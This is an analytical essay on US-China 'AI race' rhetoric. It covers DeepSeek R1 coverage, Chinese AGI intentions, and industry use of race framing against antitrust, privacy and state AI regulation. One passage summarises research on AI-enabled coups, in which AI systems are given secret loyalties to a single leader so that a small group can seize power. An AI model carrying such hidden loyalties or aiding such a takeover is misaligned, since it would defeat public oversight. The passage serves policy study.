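Liu and Widder compared how people in the United States and China discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They used official American texts, articles from Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), and public discussions on Reddit and Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site). They summarised how each group mainly described the Nvidia chips behind R1.

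| Texts | Dominant description of the chip |
|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Reddit | A factor in Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu | A sign that China still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software |

A Xinhuanet article said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on Zhihu were also proud of DeepSeek, but they worried about the software it ran on. Their worry implies that Chinese developers still depended on American suppliers, which makes their view closer to Amodei's than to Xinhuanet's.

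Liu and Widder argue that race talk helps to create its own evidence. American officials restrict chips, Nvidia makes a weaker chip for China, a Chinese company does well with it, and officials cite the result as a reason for more restrictions. They conclude that commentators do more than describe the race.

The comparison supports the first part of this claim better than the second. It shows that people attached very different stories to the same chip, and the loop described did happen with the H800. But each group's dominant description doesn't show how many people disagreed with it, and Reddit and Zhihu users don't represent either country's public. People can also disagree about a race that is real. China's Xinhua used race framing too, celebrating R1 as an arrival out of nowhere that had put China ahead of the United States.

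### Was China running the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, thinks it is largely fiction that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to dominate the world permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first.

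Chinese policy documents give this argument some support. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its drafters wanted to spread AI through existing industries, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population, much as the State Council had in 2017. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government said only that it would "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", so even a passage that uses it may not refer to the kind of system Schumer had in mind.

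Spending figures support the same conclusion. Phenomenal World put expected Chinese spending on AI in 2025 at $98 billion, compared with $320 billion in capital spending by four American companies. Low spending is weaker evidence of what China wants, though, because export controls limit what its companies can buy.

The goals of the 2017 plan and the stated AGI aims of several company heads are also evidence of Chinese ambition. The gap has narrowed too. Werner estimated it at about a year in 2024, while Drexel wrote in June 2026 that Chinese labs tended to trail by just months, at a fraction of the cost. Some people inside those labs also talk about a race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September 2026 that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He was mostly describing competition between companies that would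 automate his job whether or not he helped, but he also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone.

It seems that China is competing hard and that its government has not publicly committed to a race for AGI. The government could have committed secretly, or it could change its mind, perhaps because American officials keep saying the race has begun. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

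Arbel and Tokson's main objection is that AI has no finishing line, which would hold even if China were racing. The moon landing settled the space race, but a country that leads in AI has to keep its lead while rivals copy published research, hire its staff and train their own models on its models' outputs. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on its models' outputs. Faster American progress can therefore speed up China's. Arbel and Tokson argue that to win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. They think any politician who wants that should say so.

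Amodei's case for keeping a lead is the best answer to them. In his January 2025 essay, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China’s access to AI chips is existentially important*, he argued that models smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become durable. A reader of the essay objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. Another commenter replied that China probably still wouldn't have enough chips to run them at a competitive scale.

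The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead, because returns usually diminish and progress would run into limits on hardware and electricity. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents. Arbel and Tokson also concede that knowledge does not always spread to competitors. Companies have kept leads for decades in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips, because it depends on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. This exception covers what Amodei wants to control, so Arbel and Tokson's argument is much weaker against restricting chips, though it is strong against rushing out new models and cutting safety work to do it.

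By late 2026 the race language was as strong as ever, even as more people called for AI development to slow down. Trump played down those calls in September and declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his government was also holding talks with China about AI, which the White House had started to call "superintelligence", and he and Xi Jinping were due to continue the discussion in Shenzhen in November.

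## How did critics' charges about concentrated power change?

Academic critics were challenging race framing within months of Putin's remark. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), a conference paper dated November 2017, warned that both the rhetoric and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. It also acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis in fact, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

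A government could cut corners or start a war out of sincere fear, no matter who profits from talk of a race. Other critics focused on who profits, and objected to power concentration, meaning the gathering of economic, political or military power in a few companies or officials who are hard to hold to account. In 2018 they were mostly worried about the size of companies such as Facebook. By 2025 some of them were asking who would control the US government.

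### China as a shield against antitrust and privacy law

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. An Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes. If senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, treats the notes as an early example of companies using China to argue against antitrust law.

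Zuckerberg made a similar argument about privacy at the hearing, warning that strict rules on features such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Transformer contrasts this with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, when he was courting the Chinese government. In 2019 his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that people worried about the size of Chinese technology companies as well as American ones, and that the Chinese companies were "not going to be broken up".

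By 2021 the industry was citing national security to argue against antitrust legislation. Members of Congress had introduced several antitrust bills, and that September the CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, published a white paper against them. The CCIA objected that one bill would force American companies to share data with other organisations, including foreign ones, and that another would severely restrict their mergers while leaving foreign rivals free to make acquisitions. Twelve former senior security officials then signed a similarly worded letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

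Those ties are a good reason not to treat the signatories as independent experts, but their objections still need an answer. Forced data sharing could create a security risk, and a merger rule that covers only American companies could favour foreign buyers. Congress could have dealt with both problems by amending the bills, so they were weak reasons to drop the bills.

Joe Biden had already rejected the general argument in a July 2021 executive order, declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not tolerance of monopolies at home. The Chinese government was also making Sandberg's comparison harder to defend by fining Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology companies. The fines did not break up the companies, and some China specialists thought Beijing mainly wanted them to follow its industrial policy. Even so, the Chinese government evidently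 did not think it had to leave its leading companies alone to compete with America.

None of the bills the CCIA attacked became law. Lobbyists had used many other arguments against them, so the bills' failure doesn't show that the argument about China worked.

The privacy argument rested on a weaker factual claim, that Chinese companies could do what they liked with people's data. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American companies back in a "global race with China to lead the world in AI". By then China had a growing body of data protection law, while the United States still had no general federal privacy law. The AI Now Institute concedes that China may enforce its laws poorly and that the state's own surveillance is well documented, but a government that spies on its citizens can still restrict how companies use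 their data.

### Influence inside government

From about 2021, critics paid more attention to companies' role in making policy. They often called the problem regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

The NSCAI was an obvious target for critics because its members had ties to the big cloud companies. In 2021 Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had co-founded AI Now, objected to its proposal for a national AI research infrastructure. She pointed out that technology executives were asking the government to pay for it in the name of "democratizing" access to AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) cites Whittaker and adds that the money would go to research that served the industry's interest in ever larger models.

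In its 2023 analysis, the AI Now Institute explained in more detail how this could happen. The commissioners had also worried about concentration, noting that startups struggled to pay for computing and that the largest companies were drawing talent away from everyone else. Officials then developed the idea of shared computing into a plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would rely on partnerships with private companies. In the near term, only the big cloud providers could supply enough capacity, so public money would go to the same companies whose dominance had worried the commissioners.

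In support of the scheme, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which takes credit for the idea, said that cloud companies were already spending huge sums to keep their systems up to date, so the government did not need to build its own. This is a reasonable defence of renting, because a university researcher with rented computing is better off than one with none. But it doesn't answer the complaint about power, since the same companies would still decide what to charge.

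The critics also had policy commitments. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead AI Now, had advised the Federal Trade Commission when its chair, Lina Khan, was trying to restrain the largest technology companies.

Leach looked for industry influence in Congress by studying six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme. She found that industry witnesses and senators often shared the belief that AI was unstoppable and would bring enormous benefits. They also tended to assume that American AI companies were serving the nation's values and interests, an assumption she calls "AI nationalism". For example, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to weigh security concerns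 against "preserving the U.S. lead".

The study is weaker evidence of capture than Leach suggests. She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but she lists only eight of the 21 in that category alone. Another five belong to it partly or as former employees. These five include Yoshua Bengio, an academic who had called for a pause in AI development, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. Leach also does not count how often each belief came up.

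Leach's examples do not show that senators learned AI nationalism from the industry witnesses, either. Senator Chris Coons raised his concern about AI that reinforces "the Chinese system" at the first hearing. Dally testified at the third hearing. Rijul Gupta, the AI executive whom Leach quotes warning against Chinese-style regulation, testified at the fifth. Coons may have heard the argument from a lobbyist beforehand, but the hearings can't show that.

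The campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is more direct evidence of an industry using race framing against a particular law. The bill would have required companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives. According to Transformer, the website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

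The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people were using them for anything risky. The campaign may have made a veto easier, but Newsom's explanation is little evidence that fear of China decided it.

### Oligarchy and executive power

In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, Biden warned that an oligarchy was taking shape in America and that a "tech-industrial complex" could endanger the country. He was adapting Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex. In the same speech he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. The two positions were compatible but hard to act on together, because the companies he was worried about owned much of the computing power that American leadership would require. The day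 before the speech, he had ordered federal agencies to make land available for AI data centres.

Critics found more evidence of an alliance between the industry and the state once Donald Trump took office. His inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and $1 million from Sam Altman personally. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, another appointee, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

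After the 2024 election, the AI Now Institute urged campaigners to treat AI as a fight about power instead of progress. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) described the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law, a much broader charge than the one about Facebook's size.

These critics could point to the suggestions for the AI Action Plan that OpenAI sent the government in March 2025. Transformer found that the document mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data.

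*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also cites copyright as a rule that OpenAI opposed by pointing to the race. OpenAI's argument has some force, because Chinese developers might train on the same books and articles without paying for them. But the same argument could excuse an American company from almost any cost that a Chinese competitor avoids. In this case, writers and publishers would go unpaid to give OpenAI an advantage.

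In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice," in which a country gives up safety oversight in the hope of winning. He argues that the policy fails even as a way to win. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead from deregulation would probably be short. He concludes that the idea survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories. That doesn't quite follow, since people can also support a bad policy because they think it will work.

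Congress put the argument to its biggest test that May, when the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The best case for the moratorium, which had little to do with China, was that fifty different sets of rules could be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. But Congress had no comprehensive federal law ready to replace the state ones.

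On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. In December Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The moratorium would mainly have shifted power to companies, by stopping state officials from restraining them. Trump's order also strengthened the president, who acted alone after Congress had declined to act.

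Officials can use such power to hurt companies as well as help them. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over using its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. The term "oligarchy" fits this case poorly because the government was the stronger party.

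Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, considered both kinds of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Coups have traditionally required soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a head of state or the head of an AI company might need very few human supporters. Someone could train the systems to obey one leader, give them secret loyalties, or keep the most powerful capabilities for a small group. The researchers were worried that a few people would monopolise AI within a country, whereas Putin's 2017 warning was about one country monopolising it.

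The researchers' argument is about what future systems might make possible, so past coups can't prove or disprove it. Race rhetoric isn't its main subject, but a government trying to reach AGI before China would have reasons to concentrate development in a few secretive projects and to give AI military roles quickly. Both would make it easier for a small group to take control. Their proposed remedies include auditing systems for hidden loyalties and sharing access to powerful capabilities more widely, which are harder to do quickly and in secret.

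Defenders of the race make a strong counterargument that losing it could concentrate power even more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that AI would soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and that the United States and its allies therefore had to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. China has fewer independent courts, newspapers and elections to restrain whoever controls its AI. But this is a reason to protect such restraints in America during a race, not to remove them in order to go faster.

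### Does race talk cause the concentration?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about corner-cutting in 2018, and by 2026 he was also writing about the industry's political power. "When the Chips are Down" (2026), a preprint he wrote with three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the race with China to seek military partnerships, lighter regulation and, in some cases, export controls. Amadori and colleagues quote a stronger version of the charge, that many prominent promoters of the race stand to benefit directly through investments, regulatory changes and influence.

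Critics of the race story have interests too. Shakeel Hashim, who co-wrote the preprint, edits Transformer, and another co-author wrote Transformer's article based on the preprint while a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports the Tarbell Center. It has funded RAND and CSET, which the article lists among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's China policy, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. The same foundation has supported both critics of the race story and some of the institutions that helped spread it.

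There is good evidence that companies benefited, but it doesn't establish their motives. Transformer accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It also cites Axios reporters who wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Officials would have had less reason to keep bringing up the race in private if it had been only a sales pitch, though companies might still have persuaded them.

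Companies were not the only source of the idea. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and found that officials and policy commentators largely drove the "cold war" framing because they saw AI's military uses as vital to national security.

The companies also disagreed with each other, as Anthropic and Nvidia did over chip sales to China. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, sided with Nvidia against tighter controls. This disagreement fits the charge that companies describe their own interests as the nation's, but it counts against a single industry plan.

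Race arguments have had mixed success in Washington, although Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that there you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The moratorium on state laws failed by 98 votes, and Congress never provided most of the money that the NSCAI had asked for. Phenomenal World reports that national security experts objected to the renewed H20 sales but did not change Trump's mind. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the American government has not raced consistently. But race arguments sometimes prevailed against a powerful company, as when the 2022 chip controls went ahead even though they reduced Nvidia's sales.

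It seems most likely that race talk helps people who already have access to government and another argument for what they want. In California it accompanied several other objections to SB 1047, and in Trump's Washington it accompanied campaign money and personal connections. Nobody has separated the effect of race talk from the effects of these other factors. AI would also tend to concentrate power even without race talk, because few companies can afford the chips, electricity and staff needed to train the most advanced models.
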